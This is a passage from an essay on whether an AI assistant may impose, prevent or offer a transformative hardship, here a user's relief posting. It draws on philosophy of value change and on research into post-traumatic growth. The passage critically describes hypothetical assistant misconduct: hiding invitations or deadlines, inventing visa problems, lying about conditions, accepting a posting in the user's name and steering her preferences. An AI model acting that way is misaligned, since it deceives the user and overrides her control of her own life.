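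The same reader tried stricter criteria and found problems with each. One criterion treats a change as illegitimate if something physically interferes with the brain, but antidepressants do that. Another requires that the person took a drug voluntarily, but she might not have known that it could, in rare cases, cause psychosis. A third requires that she foresaw the change and accepted it, but someone could accept money to become slightly more willing to commit murder, and then find the next such offer a little easier to accept.

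Another reader suggested that some good changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, which is safe only if the person doesn't stop halfway. A rule that requires being able to turn back would forbid these changes. Ammann accepted this drawback. She would rather miss some good changes than rely on a guess about what an idealised version of the person would approve, partly because there may be more than one such version.

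A more basic objection was that a person's deepest values shouldn't change at all, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change in the means of pursuing them. That explanation fits the commuter who switches to the train, but it is harder to apply to Lena unless we describe her deepest value so vaguely ("to live well") that it no longer helps her choose.

Another difficulty is that Lena has to correct any mistake herself, and the posting changes what she would count as one. She can resign and fly home whenever she likes, so in one sense she keeps control throughout. But by the sixth month she may no longer want to leave, and then being able to leave is of little use to her. Elsa's situation is worse because the cult attacked her judgement, but an outsider who saw only that both women had stayed couldn't tell the two cases apart.

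The assistant could reduce this problem by asking Lena beforehand which changes in herself would worry her. She might say that she would want to come home if she stopped calling her sister or began to despise her old friends. The assistant could remind her of this in the sixth month and leave the decision to her. Lena might still dismiss her earlier warning, but she would at least have heard it.

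### A right to find out and a right to refuse

Ammann's account concerns the process of change, but philosophers have also asked when others may interfere with a person's choice to begin it. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to discover for themselves who they will become by making a transformative choice, and that others may try to prevent the choice only when something outweighs that right.

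Akhlaghi holds that some plausible answers that appeal to whether the choice would be good for the person fail because the experience is transformative. If Lena can't know what the posting would be worth to her, her friends presumably can't either, so they have little basis for their confident warnings.

The right is demanding. According to the University of Cambridge, someone may violate it by telling an adult friend not to take a job or move abroad. But Akhlaghi doesn't expect people to make these choices alone. Christ's College, Cambridge, where he worked on the idea, reports that he accepts some advice, such as factual information, when the person has asked for it.

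On this view, the assistant wrongs Lena if it hides the dinner invitation or the extended deadline, even if she would have been happier at home. It may also wrong her by telling her, unprompted, that she shouldn't go. It does not wrong her by answering her questions about malaria.

*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) rejects the right and argues that Akhlaghi's account does no better than its rivals on the problem of what people can know. The charge seems at least partly fair, because to decide whether something outweighs Lena's right, her friends need some idea of how badly the posting might turn out, which they supposedly can't know. In practice they would rely on ordinary evidence, such as how many workers come home injured.

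Akhlaghi asks about attempts to stop someone from changing, but Lena's assistant might be more likely to push her to change. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right not to undergo transformative experiences. By declining, a person affirms the choices that made her who she is. Silver adds that many supposed moral demands would require people to transform themselves, so meeting them would mean giving up this right as well as making a large sacrifice. If the assistant told Lena that she ought to go because the camp needs nurses, she could answer that the camp's need doesn't oblige her to become someone else. That answer probably doesn't always succeed, since some moral demands seem worth changing for.

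Silver also observes that Akhlaghi's right may be more than one right. Lena may be free to take the posting, meaning she has no duty to avoid it. She may also have a claim that other people not obstruct her. An assistant has to respect that claim whatever it thinks of her choice.

### Harm for the sake of a benefit

The posting would also hurt. In a 1999 paper on the ethics of having children, the philosopher of law Seana Shiffrin examined whether someone may harm a person to benefit her. Her best-known example is a rich man who wants to share his gold with the people of a nearby island. He can't communicate with them, so he drops gold bars worth millions from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one bar breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky.

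Unlucky gets to keep the gold, and he agrees that he is better off overall. He is even glad, in a way, that it happened. But he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if asked, and he thinks his hesitation would have been reasonable. Shiffrin concludes that the rich man wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation.

Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from something worse. The rescuer does nothing wrong. The gold may be worth more to Unlucky than an unbroken arm, so the size of the gain can't fully explain the difference between the cases. She argues that preventing a greater harm can justify inflicting a lesser one without consent, but providing what she calls a pure benefit cannot.

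This requires an account of harm that doesn't depend only on whether someone ends up worse off. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, a set of lecture notes, introduces the problem through Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful condition. It is therefore unclear whether the condition leaves him worse off than he would have been. Shiffrin holds that a harm is a state, such as pain or disability, that sets a person's life or circumstances at odds with her will. Lena's months of exhaustion would count as harm on this view even if she later treasured them.

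Like Unlucky's, her later approval would then be sincere and reasonable but too late to serve as consent. This explains what is wrong with forcing the posting on Lena better than the suspicion that her gladness must be a symptom of what happened to her. Her assistant can accept that her gladness would be justified and still have no right to send her.

The distinction between preventing harm and providing a benefit is sometimes unclear. If Lena were sinking into a depression at home, the assistant might describe the posting as a rescue. In the example, though, she rates her present life at 6, and nothing terrible will happen to her if she stays. Parents make children practise scales and learn algebra, sometimes miserably, for benefits the children could live without. One reply is that parents have authority over small children that nobody has over Lena.

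### Imposing, preventing, permitting and offering

Put together, these arguments separate things an assistant might do that the earlier objectives treat as equivalent whenever they lead to the same outcome.

The AI would impose the hardship on Lena if it accepted the posting in her name or lied about the conditions to get her to accept. Shiffrin's argument rules this out because the posting would benefit Lena rather than rescue her from harm, and Ammann's argument also rules it out because Lena would not be directing the change. Both arguments apply even if the AI is 99% confident that she would be grateful.

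The assistant would prevent the hardship by deleting the organisation's letters or inventing a problem with her visa. Akhlaghi's right and Ammann's worry about obstruction both apply here. Sparing someone pain is normally kind, so the assistant might easily mistake this interference for good service.

If Lena has decided to go and the assistant doesn't interfere, it permits a hardship that she has chosen. But suppose her contract contains a clause that would leave her stranded for a year, and the assistant says nothing because it predicts that being stranded would change her for the better. Although it hasn't acted on her directly, she relies on it to read her contracts and would ask it to warn her if she knew. Its silence is much closer to imposing the year on her than to respecting her choice.

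Finally, it could offer her the posting. It would tell her that the position exists, what it is like and what people say about it years later, and then help with whatever she decided. If a gentler route might lead to something similar, an honest offer would include that too. Unlike Unlucky, Lena would then have the chance to consent.

Paul's argument raises a doubt about that consent, since Lena can't know what the posting will be like for her. But patients consent to operations they have never had, knowing the risks and that they might hate the recovery, and Lena can agree to the posting on similar terms. Her agreement makes the hardship something she took on, though it doesn't show that the posting will be good for her.

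Offers can gradually become pressure. An assistant that mentions the posting every morning, or waits to mention it until Lena has had a bad day at the office, is still only offering it. Judging these cases requires some idea of how a helper ought to behave.

### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the standards of a role instead of with anyone's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. They think developers already align systems this way more than they realise. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they are mostly applying a standard for good answers, so their judgements are evidence about that standard.

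Their sketch of a good assistant fits Lena's case closely. The assistant doesn't assume it knows her values or that what she wants in one part of her life carries over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard and some options may not be comparable, and it doesn't pretend to know which is better. It helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about what she chooses. It lets her values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people's interests, including those of anyone who depends on her at home.

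The proposal's main attraction is that the assistant no longer has to decide between a 6 and an 8. It can do its job well whether Lena stays or goes. A good careers adviser doesn't need a theory of personal identity, and Carroll and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because humans often help each other acceptably without one.

But the proposal relies on a prior notion of acceptable change, so it faces the same difficulties as in the cases of Finley and the hanging bridge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Ammann for this notion and leave the detailed standards for society to negotiate. They suggest training assistants on human judgements about ideal assistance. This is feasible, but people disagree about what good helpers do. Some would want a friend to say "go, you'll regret it if you don't", while others would find that presumptuous.

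Neutrality is also hard to achieve. The assistant has to mention one option first and decide whether the story of a worker who came home broken is representative enough to include. A good assistant can at least tell Lena about these choices when they matter.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to express standards of this kind mathematically. Their system is designed to improve a person's well-being, as the system estimates it, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

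- *Inner coherence* limits how much conflict the system may create between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she may regret the course of events when she looks back at the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences, compared with a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
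- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Epistemic integrity is most relevant to Lena's case. It rules out glamorising the camp. It would also require the assistant to tell her about the extended deadline, because her belief that she has until Friday becomes false when the organisation gives her another month. Keeping her options open supports asking her employer to hold her job.

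The test of reflective endorsement doesn't help choose between Lena's two paths. Like the final-reward objective, it judges events by her preferences at the end, and she would have little to regret on either path. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer period as an alternative, but her approval is stable on both paths.

Bounded influence limits the average shift in preferences, so it can still allow a small chance of a very large shift. Suppose the Lena who stays has ratings of (7, 2) and the Lena who goes has ratings of (3, 8), a total difference of 10 points. If she would certainly stay under the baseline policy, an assistant that gives her a 10% chance of going moves the average by 1 point a year. An influence budget of 1 point a year would therefore let the assistant persuade her to accept a 10% chance of a completely different life, by any method the other constraints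 allow.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open. They suggest comparing an educational system's influence with a human tutor's instead of with no teaching. They also acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for someone whose preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination. These concessions are sensible, but someone then has to judge which influences are normal before the formula can restrict the rest. Nobody has yet set the framework's distances, limits or budgets, and Kanwal and Tran present its five constraints as one reasonable selection among several.

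### Published rules and what people do with advice

Developers already publish some rules about how their models may influence users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. OpenAI, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts, and asks it to support users' connections with other people.

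Endorsement on reflection works well for the code, since the person will presumably feel the same way next year. But Lena would endorse different things depending on whether she reflected before or after the posting. Another test in Anthropic's constitution suits her case better. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that hid the dinner invitation would fail that test today, whatever Lena came to think later. The test is less useful against open persuasion, since an assistant could pass it while telling her, "I'm going to keep bringing this up because I think you'll thank me."

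Open persuasion matters because people tend to act on what these systems tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues reported a randomised trial with about 2,300 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, the advice had produced no lasting gain in well-being over a casual conversation with the AI.

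The 75% is self-reported, and some of those people would probably have done the same thing anyway. Most of the advice would have concerned steps much smaller than a relief posting, and a few weeks is too short to detect a change in values. Still, the result makes it hard to regard a recommendation as just one more piece of information for Lena to consider. If she asks "Should I go?" and her assistant says yes, that may largely settle the matter, so the assistant has a reason to answer first with facts and questions, even when it has a view.

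### Preferences about how one changes

Whether a process is acceptable often depends on what the person wants done to her, so judging the process may not free the assistant from choosing between Lena's preferences, as it was meant to. If an assistant hides someone's cigarettes, for example, whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether she asked it to. Similarly, a recruit may join the army hoping that the training will break her old habits, and a novice may enter a convent to give up directing her own life.

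Carroll and colleagues suggest an extension to their model that would let Lena rate such changes directly. She could say that she is happy for friends or her own experiences to change her, but doesn't want her assistant to talk her into anything. Bob's and Diana's cases would no longer be mathematically identical if Diana wanted someone to push her and Bob didn't.

The extension would give the assistant information it badly needs, but preferences about change can change too. Suppose Lena now rates being talked into the posting at −5. The returned Lena, who has learned to value blunt advice, might rate it at +1 and wish that someone had done it sooner. Similarly, a cult could teach Elsa that surrendering her judgement is the highest good. The rows of the table would then disagree about preferences for change as well, and asking what Lena prefers about those preferences would only repeat the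 problem.

Shiffrin's argument depends on this least. A person gives consent at a particular time, so the assistant has to ask Lena and accept a refusal. It doesn't have to forecast her consent, compare its strength across selves or decide which version of her is the wisest.

This gives the present Lena special authority, but it is narrower than what the initial-reward objective gives her. She can refuse what someone proposes to do to her now, but she can't use her present ratings to govern the next ten years, because each later Lena will be able to refuse too. If she goes to the camp and then wants to stay on, the assistant can't use what she said before she left as grounds for bringing her home, unless, like Parfit's Russian, she had asked to be held to her word.

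## Whether growth reported after adversity is real

An honest offer of the posting would include what returned workers say about it years later, and many would probably say it made them better people. If that were true, Lena's assistant could tell her something that both her present and later selves might care about. Psychologists have studied such claims for about thirty years and disagree about how far to believe them.

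The psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun introduced the term post-traumatic growth in the mid-1990s for positive changes that come from struggling with the effects of a traumatic event. In their theory, the event shatters some of a person's basic assumptions, such as that the world is fair or that she controls what happens to her, and she grows by rebuilding them. *Posttraumatic Growth as a Pathway to Wellness for Individuals and Organizations* (2025), a review from the institute that Tedeschi now chairs, compares this to rebuilding a city after an earthquake. At first the survivor can't keep thoughts of the event away. As she learns to manage her anxiety, she starts to think about it more deliberately, often with the help of someone who listens without judging, and gradually works out a new story of her life.

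Growth in this sense is more than recovery, because the person has to end up better off than she was before the event. Tedeschi and Calhoun identified five domains in which this can happen:

- closer and more compassionate relationships
- new possibilities, such as a different career
- a sense of personal strength
- a greater appreciation of life
- spiritual or existential change

### What people report

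Most researchers measure growth with Tedeschi and Calhoun's Posttraumatic Growth Inventory. Respondents rate how much they have changed as a result of their crisis on 21 statements, such as "I have more compassion for others". Each rating runs from 0 (no change) to 5 (a very great change), so totals range from 0 to 105. Researchers often treat 63, an average of 3 per statement, as the threshold for moderate to high growth.

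Growth looks common by this method. In *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?* (2022), an essay for the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology, the psychologist Eranda Jayawickreme writes that 58% to 83% of survivors report positive change in at least some part of their lives. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* (2026), by Gendre, Soubelet and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis that put the rate of moderate to high growth at 52.6%. Gendre and colleagues found lower rates when they surveyed 244 adults in France three times over a year about the most significant traumatic event of their lives. Each time, between 25% and 30% reached the threshold for moderate to high growth.

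All of these figures describe perceived growth, the improvement people report when asked to look back. Measured growth is improvement found by comparing measurements from before and after the event. Gendre and colleagues followed people for a year, but the events had happened about nine years earlier on average, and nobody had measured the participants beforehand.

The researchers grouped participants by how their reported growth, post-traumatic stress symptoms and ways of thinking developed over the year. A quarter reported high growth, and their symptoms fell. They also had more social support than the others, and had questioned their basic beliefs more than those who reported little growth. This roughly fits Tedeschi and Calhoun's theory. But the same group scored highest on a test of positive illusions, such as unrealistic optimism, and symptoms fell in the other groups too, including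 the 29.5% who reported little growth.

The study gives another reason to doubt that people were reporting amounts of change. In the first survey they rated how much they had changed since the event, and in the later surveys how much they had changed in the past six months. About 30% reached the threshold in the first survey, and 25% and 28% did in the later ones, even though those ratings covered only six months. Many people were probably just describing how they saw themselves at the time, though some may still have been changing quickly after nine years.

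### Why people may misjudge their own growth

Jayawickreme's ISSEP essay lists five steps a person must go through to answer a single item properly. She has to judge how compassionate she is now, remember how compassionate she was before the event, compare the two, estimate the size of the difference, and decide how much of it the event caused. People don't seem to do this. Gupta's *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* describes an experiment by Adriel Boals, Crystal Park and Elizabeth Griffith in which some students took the standard inventory and others took a simplified version that required only one step. Those who took the standard version spent only about half a second longer per item.

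The last step, deciding what caused the change, may be the hardest. In unpublished work that Gupta also reports, Boals let people say whether they had changed because of a traumatic event or despite it, and about half chose "despite". A relief worker who comes home more patient at 35 than she was at 30 might have changed anyway.

Memory can also change to suit a person's needs. Shelley Taylor, who studied women with cancer, argued that people under threat restore their self-esteem and sense of control by adopting flattering beliefs about themselves. Experiments by McFarland and Alvaro suggest that one way people do this is by taking a lower view of who they used to be. Lena could come home convinced that she had been timid and selfish before the posting, when she had been neither. Her rating of 3 for the life she left would then rest partly on a false memory, and might rise if the memory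 were corrected.

Other people's expectations matter too. Stories in which suffering leads to wisdom are familiar from religion and literature, and survivors may describe their own lives in the same way. Gendre and colleagues suggest that such stories are more prominent in the United States than in France. The inventory encourages such stories because its lowest score, 0, means "no change", so someone who has become less compassionate has no way to report it. A later version by Tedeschi and colleagues also covers changes for the worse, but researchers use it less.

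*What makes a thriver?* points out that people also report growth after positive experiences, when they have no distress to relieve. This is evidence against the view that perceived growth is purely a way of coping with pain, but it doesn't show that the growth is real, since people could also misremember their earlier selves after a happy event.

### People who don't answer

Even if every survivor judged her own growth perfectly, a survey could mislead because of the people missing from it. Suppose 100 people go through some hardship, a researcher surveys them all, and 60 reply. Of those 60, 45 (75%) say they are glad it happened. The share of all 100 who are glad could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 40 who didn't reply are glad, to 85%, if all of them are. The replies can't narrow this range, and surveying ten times as many people wouldn't either if the same proportion replied.

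People who drop out of these studies are sometimes worse off than those who stay, but not always. In the French study, those who answered only the first survey had more psychological symptoms and less support than those who continued. But in a study of American students by Boals and two colleagues, those who dropped out had been slightly less distressed at the start than those who came back for the second survey. An assistant therefore can't apply a standard correction for dropout.

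The range can be wide in real data. The French study began with 433 people, and the researchers had usable answers from 189 of them at the last survey. Of those 189, 52 (28%) reached the threshold for moderate to high growth. If we assume nothing about the other 244, the figure for all 433 could be anywhere from 12% to 68%.

If Lena's assistant collected testimony from returned relief workers, it would face the same problem. Those who went home early might never have joined the mailing list, and those who had a terrible time might not want to write about it.

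### Students before and after a traumatic event

To find out whether people really changed after adversity, researchers have to measure them before it happens. Nobody knows who is about to have an accident or lose a relative, so one solution is to measure a large group and wait. For *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009), Frazier, Tennen and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 undergraduates twice, two months apart, and 122 of them went through a traumatic event between the surveys.

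In both surveys, the students described their present lives in the areas the inventory covers, such as relationships and sense of meaning. They also completed a version of the inventory reworded to ask about their current state rather than change. Each student's measured growth was the difference between their answers in the first and second surveys. At the end, those who had been through a traumatic event also took the standard inventory, which gave their perceived growth.

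Perceived growth was only weakly related to measured growth. Scores on the standard inventory had a correlation of just 0.22 with change on the reworded one, and were mostly unrelated to change on the other measures. Students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, whereas those with more measured growth had become less distressed.

Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, repeated the study over a semester with 64 students who had been through a traumatic event. The correlation was −0.22, which is not clearly different from zero in so small a group. Perceived growth was again associated with rising distress, and also with a tendency to cope by avoidance, such as refusing to believe that something has happened.

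A correlation near zero doesn't by itself show that nobody grew. If every student had improved by exactly the same amount, measured growth would not correlate with anything. So the averages matter too. The 64 students scored about 5 points lower on the reworded inventory after the traumatic event than before it. On the standard inventory, which gave them no way to report a decline, the same students averaged 38, a score that implies a fair amount of growth.

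Boals and colleagues took one result from this study as a sign that people perceive their general change accurately. At the end of the semester, students also rated how they had been doing at the beginning, on the same items and with no mention of any event. Subtracting that rating from their current one gave a second estimate of how much they thought they had changed. Among the 64 students, this estimate had a correlation of 0.67 with measured growth.

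The 0.67 exaggerates this accuracy, because both numbers contain the same final rating:

$$\text{measured change} = \text{rating now} - \text{rating then},$$

$$\text{perceived general change} = \text{rating now} - \text{remembered rating}.$$

If a student was in a good mood at the second survey, both differences would go up. Even if all three ratings were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the two differences would have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between students' remembered and original ratings is a better guide. It was 0.59 across everyone who completed both surveys, after only about three months.

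People remember something about how they used to be, but not reliably over a period of years. How researchers ask the question also seems to matter. Students were more accurate when they rated the past and the present separately than when they had to say how much a crisis had changed them.

Other results are mostly consistent with this. Owenz and Fowers studied people before and after the end of a romantic relationship, and found that those who were more optimistic at the start later perceived more growth but did not show more growth when measured. Jarrett reports their concern that therapists and self-help writers were already promoting growth based on such limited evidence. Boals and colleagues list several more studies in which scores on the inventory did not track measured change, and one important exception, Iimura and Taku's study of students starting high school.

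### Character in the pandemic

Gander and Wagner (2021), in *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, studied the first wave of COVID-19, which affected nearly everyone at once. They contacted German-speaking adults who had taken a test of 24 character strengths, such as bravery and gratitude, before the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, 366 of them reported how they thought they had changed, and 150 chose to retake the test.

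On average, people thought they had improved in 21 of the 24 strengths, but their test scores rose in only two, humility and prudence. The difference was greatest for gratitude, where participants reported an increase of nearly one standard deviation but their test scores had not changed. For a typical strength, the correlation between perceived and measured change was 0.07.

With 24 separate tests, about one would look like a real change by chance. Chance could explain the small increase in humility, but the increase in prudence was clearer. It makes sense that people became more careful during an epidemic, and the increase in prudence suggests that the measure could detect change.

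Most participants also described how someone close to them had changed. Averaged over the sample, the strengths they thought had grown most in themselves were largely the ones they thought had grown most in the other person, with a correlation of 0.81. Neither set of perceived changes resembled the measured changes. Participants may have been describing a shared idea of what a pandemic does to people. Similarly, if an assistant checks Lena's account of herself by asking her sister, the sister's agreement may not be independent evidence, since she may have heard the same stories about relief work.

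Gander and Wagner also show how researchers without earlier measurements could wrongly conclude that the crisis had built character. On the retest, people who reported more growth scored higher than others on 12 of the 24 strengths, including gratitude and kindness. But reported growth was related to the *change* in people's scores for only one strength, spirituality. People who had already been more grateful before the pandemic were more likely to report growth afterwards. Some of what the inventory measures seems to be a person's usual outlook.

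For many of these people, the pandemic was much milder than a relief posting. Most were well educated and still working, and they retook the test only a few months after the restrictions began.

### Soldiers before and after deployment

Military deployment is closer to Lena's case. It lasts months, takes people away from home, may be dangerous, and has a start date that researchers know in advance. In *Study on deployed soldiers indicates that personalities are surprisingly stable* (Dolan, 2020), the psychologist William Chopik says that soldiers often describe deployment as a transformational experience. He and his colleagues tested this by surveying more than 212,000 US soldiers once before their first deployment and up to three times afterwards.

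Chopik, Kelley and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual and experiential predictors of character development across the deployment cycle* that about 63% of soldiers had much the same character strengths two and a half years after deployment as six months before it. The rest declined in areas such as warmth and self-control, and never fully returned to their earlier level. The method could have identified a group whose strengths had grown, but it found none. A further analysis of 179,026 of the soldiers found the same two groups, and the best predictor of consistently high strengths was good self-rated health before deployment.

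A small number of soldiers may still have grown, since a method that sorts people into a few typical patterns can miss rare ones. The soldiers were also young, about 25 on average, and without a comparison group of similar people who stayed home, it is hard to say how much of the decline deployment caused. But if soldiers generally came home with better character, that should have shown up in a sample this large. *Variability in the stability of personality traits across a single combat deployment*, by Dretsch, Trachik and colleagues, likewise found that anxiety rose and sociability fell among US soldiers over a 12-month deployment.

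In the Dutch study *Changing for Better or Worse?*, Iris Engelhard and her colleagues tested 479 soldiers before they went to Iraq, 382 of them five months after their return, and 331 after fifteen months. Those who reported the most growth at five months reported the most symptoms of post-traumatic stress at fifteen months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trauma of War, Illusion of Growth* presents the study as a test of whether military programmes should promote perceived growth.

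Boals and colleagues explain how a comforting belief that one has grown could help people even if those who hold it are more distressed. Suppose one soldier's distress rises from 20 to 60, and telling himself that he has grown brings it down to 45. Another soldier's distress rises only from 20 to 30, and he feels no need for such a belief. A researcher who compares them will find that the one who reports growth is more distressed, although the belief helped him. To find out whether the belief helps, researchers would have to encourage it in some people and not in others.

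### In defence of reported growth

Tedeschi replies to the critics that trauma divides a life into before and after, which makes it easier for survivors to notice how they have changed. He also thinks the student studies were too short, telling Gupta, "You can't expect people to change their spiritual beliefs in eight weeks." Boals and colleagues accept that real growth may take months or years. They also acknowledge that many events on their list, such as traffic accidents, may not shake someone's beliefs severely enough to produce growth under Tedeschi and Calhoun's theory.

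The American military study followed soldiers for more than two years, so its length is less of a problem, but its measures may have missed the relevant changes. Gander and Wagner think the five domains of growth describe insights rather than stable traits. A nurse might discover in a relief camp that she is stronger than she thought, without becoming any braver, and a test of bravery would not detect this. The objection is weaker against the student studies, where researchers measured the inventory's own domains. But none of the studies described here measured those domains both before an event that overturned people's beliefs and years after it.

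Measured growth can also be inaccurate when an experience changes someone's values. Before the posting, Lena might rate her compassion at 7 out of 10. After a year with people who give up far more than she does, she might rate it at 6 because her standard for compassion has risen. She could have become more compassionate while her score fell. The opposite could happen to someone whose standards had slipped. Before-and-after questionnaires don't rely on memory, but they do rely on people using the scale the same way both times, which seems least likely after a transformative experience. Observing what people do would help, but few of these studies did.

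Jayawickreme, one of the field's best-known critics, thinks it is worth studying why so many people believe they have changed, and he notes that Frazier and colleagues found a link between perceived growth and positive ways of coping. In *Post-traumatic growth as positive personality change* (2021), he, Frank Infurna and others propose looking for lasting changes in personality, which researchers already know how to measure. He thinks researchers don't yet know whether adversity improves people and can't find out with the inventory.

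Some defenders would say that believing one has grown is valuable whether or not it is true, because a survivor may find her suffering easier to live with if she sees it as the start of something. The evidence for wider benefits is weak. *Trauma and posttraumatic growth in cancer*, a 2026 study of women with early-stage breast cancer, found no significant relationship between scores on a short version of the inventory and either mood or quality of life, although the study may have been too small to detect one. Perceived growth also doesn't seem to show the gradual increase that Tedeschi and Calhoun expected. Park and Sinnott (2018), in *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, found that scores were stable over a year among 83 survivors, and Jayawickreme says that other studies have also failed to find one.

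Researchers have also tested whether believing in one's growth helps to bring it about. Among about 800 midlife adults who had recently been through a major negative event, those who perceived more growth did not go on to show more of it over six months. The test relied partly on participants' reports of their current thoughts and behaviour, made twice a day for three weeks at a time.

I think the critics are right that the inventory is poor evidence of improvement, but they have not shown that people never improve through hardship. The studies give little reason to expect a typical person to improve, though the theory was never that everyone grows.

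### Using survivors' testimony

A returned relief worker might tell Lena's assistant, "I'm glad I went" and "It made me a kinder person." Her gladness expresses a preference, which no before-and-after study can show to be mistaken, though, as Harman argues, it may come from attachment to people she met there. Her statement about kindness is a claim about what the posting did to her, and it can be false. If the worker is glad only because she thinks the posting made her kinder, doubts about that claim make her gladness a weaker reason for Lena to go.

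The studies suggest that the second statement is weak evidence of actual growth. If the correlation between perceived and measured growth is 0.2, close to what Frazier and colleagues found, and a worker reports one standard deviation more growth than the average survivor, the best estimate of her measured growth is only 0.2 standard deviations above average. An AI trained on thousands of such reports could become very good at predicting who will say that hardship improved them while learning almost nothing about whom it improves, and more reports of the same kind would not fix that.

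When the assistant asks workers what they gained and lost, it could also ask about things that depend less on self-assessment, such as whether they still volunteer. It could also look for people who left early, and tell Lena how many never replied. If 45 of 100 past workers say they are glad and 40 can't be reached, it is more honest to tell her "at least 45%" than 75%, which is the share among those reached.

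If the assistant repeats its questions to Lena after the posting to check whether her preferences have changed, the questions could also cover her friendships and confidence. If she agreed, the assistant could also look at her behavior, such as how often she phoned her sister. Comparing her answers and behavior from before and after the posting might show her that she had changed less than she felt, or in ways she hadn't noticed, which could help her decide whether to take a second posting.

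The assistant should be careful about promising growth. Jayawickreme told Gupta that there was "something grotesque" about expecting parents whose child had died in a school shooting to come back from it, and that such expectations can push survivors to hide their suffering. If Lena's assistant had told her the posting would make her stronger and she came home frightened and short-tempered, she might think she had failed, or say she had grown only because she thought she was supposed to. The assistant might then pass her answer on to the next person as evidence.

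## Whether the growth can be had without the adversity

Even if relief work would make Lena kinder and more confident, her assistant should ask whether she could become that way less painfully. If she could, growth would be a poor reason to choose the posting, although helping the people there might still be a good one.

Someone who believes that people grow through suffering could mean several things:

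- Adversity *causes* growth, so some people who go through it improve in ways they otherwise wouldn't have.
- Adversity is *necessary* for growth, so nothing else could have improved them in those ways.
- Adversity is *part of* the growth. Nobody can have forgiven a terrible wrong, for example, unless someone wronged her.

Researchers can test whether adversity causes growth by comparing people who went through an event with similar people who didn't. One clear case of the same growth without adversity would show that adversity isn't always necessary, though it would also help an assistant to know how often gentler experiences produce that growth. But if the growth consists partly in having endured hardship, it can't be had without hardship, and no experiment could show otherwise. Whether hardship is part of the growth depends on what growth is and why it matters.

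### What nobody can have without hardship

Some philosophers propose understanding growth after trauma as growth in virtue. A virtue is a lasting, admirable trait that helps a person deal well with some part of life, such as danger or other people's needs. On this view, adversity gives people a chance to develop virtues but doesn't guarantee that they will. People can practise courage only when something frightens them, and patience only when they have something to put up with, but a frightened person may become more cowardly instead. Other virtues can develop without adversity but are most likely to develop through it. For example, a conceited athlete might learn humility from a serious injury, though she could have learned it in some other way and probably wouldn't have.

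This seems right, but it supports hardship less than it first appears to. Courage requires something frightening, but not necessarily something damaging. Lena could practise courage by speaking in public, and patience by teaching a child to read. Perhaps courage practised this way would not carry over to a real emergency, but researchers could test whether it does.

Having a trait is also different from having a history. A person can be forgiving before anyone has seriously wronged her, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it. But she can have forgiven a man for ruining her career only if he ruined it. If Lena takes the posting, she may come to treasure having got through it, and a course in resilience couldn't give her that history.

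Whether Lena would lose anything by missing relief work depends on what she values. Some people run marathons partly to have run one, and wouldn't accept a pill that made them equally fit. If Lena valued the work that way, her assistant should take it into account. She doesn't, and her later pride would be one more preference that only the experience gives her. The value of overcoming a harm also doesn't justify causing it, just as nobody should betray a friend to give her something to forgive.

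### Growth after good and bad events

The largest study of whether people need to suffer to grow is *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018), a meta-analysis of 122 studies that followed 98,436 people. Those studies yielded 364 effect sizes, each comparing a group's average at one time with its average at the start. The researchers excluded studies that relied on people's own estimates of how much they had changed, because such estimates are unreliable.

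About half of the studies had measured people before the event. For these, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{change} = b_0 + b_1 \ln(\text{months since the event} + 1),$$

where $b_0$ is the immediate effect and $b_1$ is the later trend, both in standard deviations. The table gives the results for negative physical events, such as serious illness, which the researchers used as the reference case.

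| Outcome | Studies with earlier measurements | Immediate effect | Later trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 21 | −0.48 | +0.21 |
| Mastery | 8 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Self-esteem | 29 | −0.23 (unclear) | +0.08 |
| Meaning in life | 9 | +0.11 (unclear) | −0.11 (unclear) |
| Spirituality | 8 | +0.13 (unclear) | 0.00 |

Here "unclear" means that the estimate could easily be due to chance. Relationships got worse at first, but on the fitted curve they returned to their old level after about nine months and kept improving, which is the pattern we would expect from growth. Self-esteem and mastery, a person's sense that she can manage her life and surroundings, also rose over time, but meaning in life and spirituality did not.

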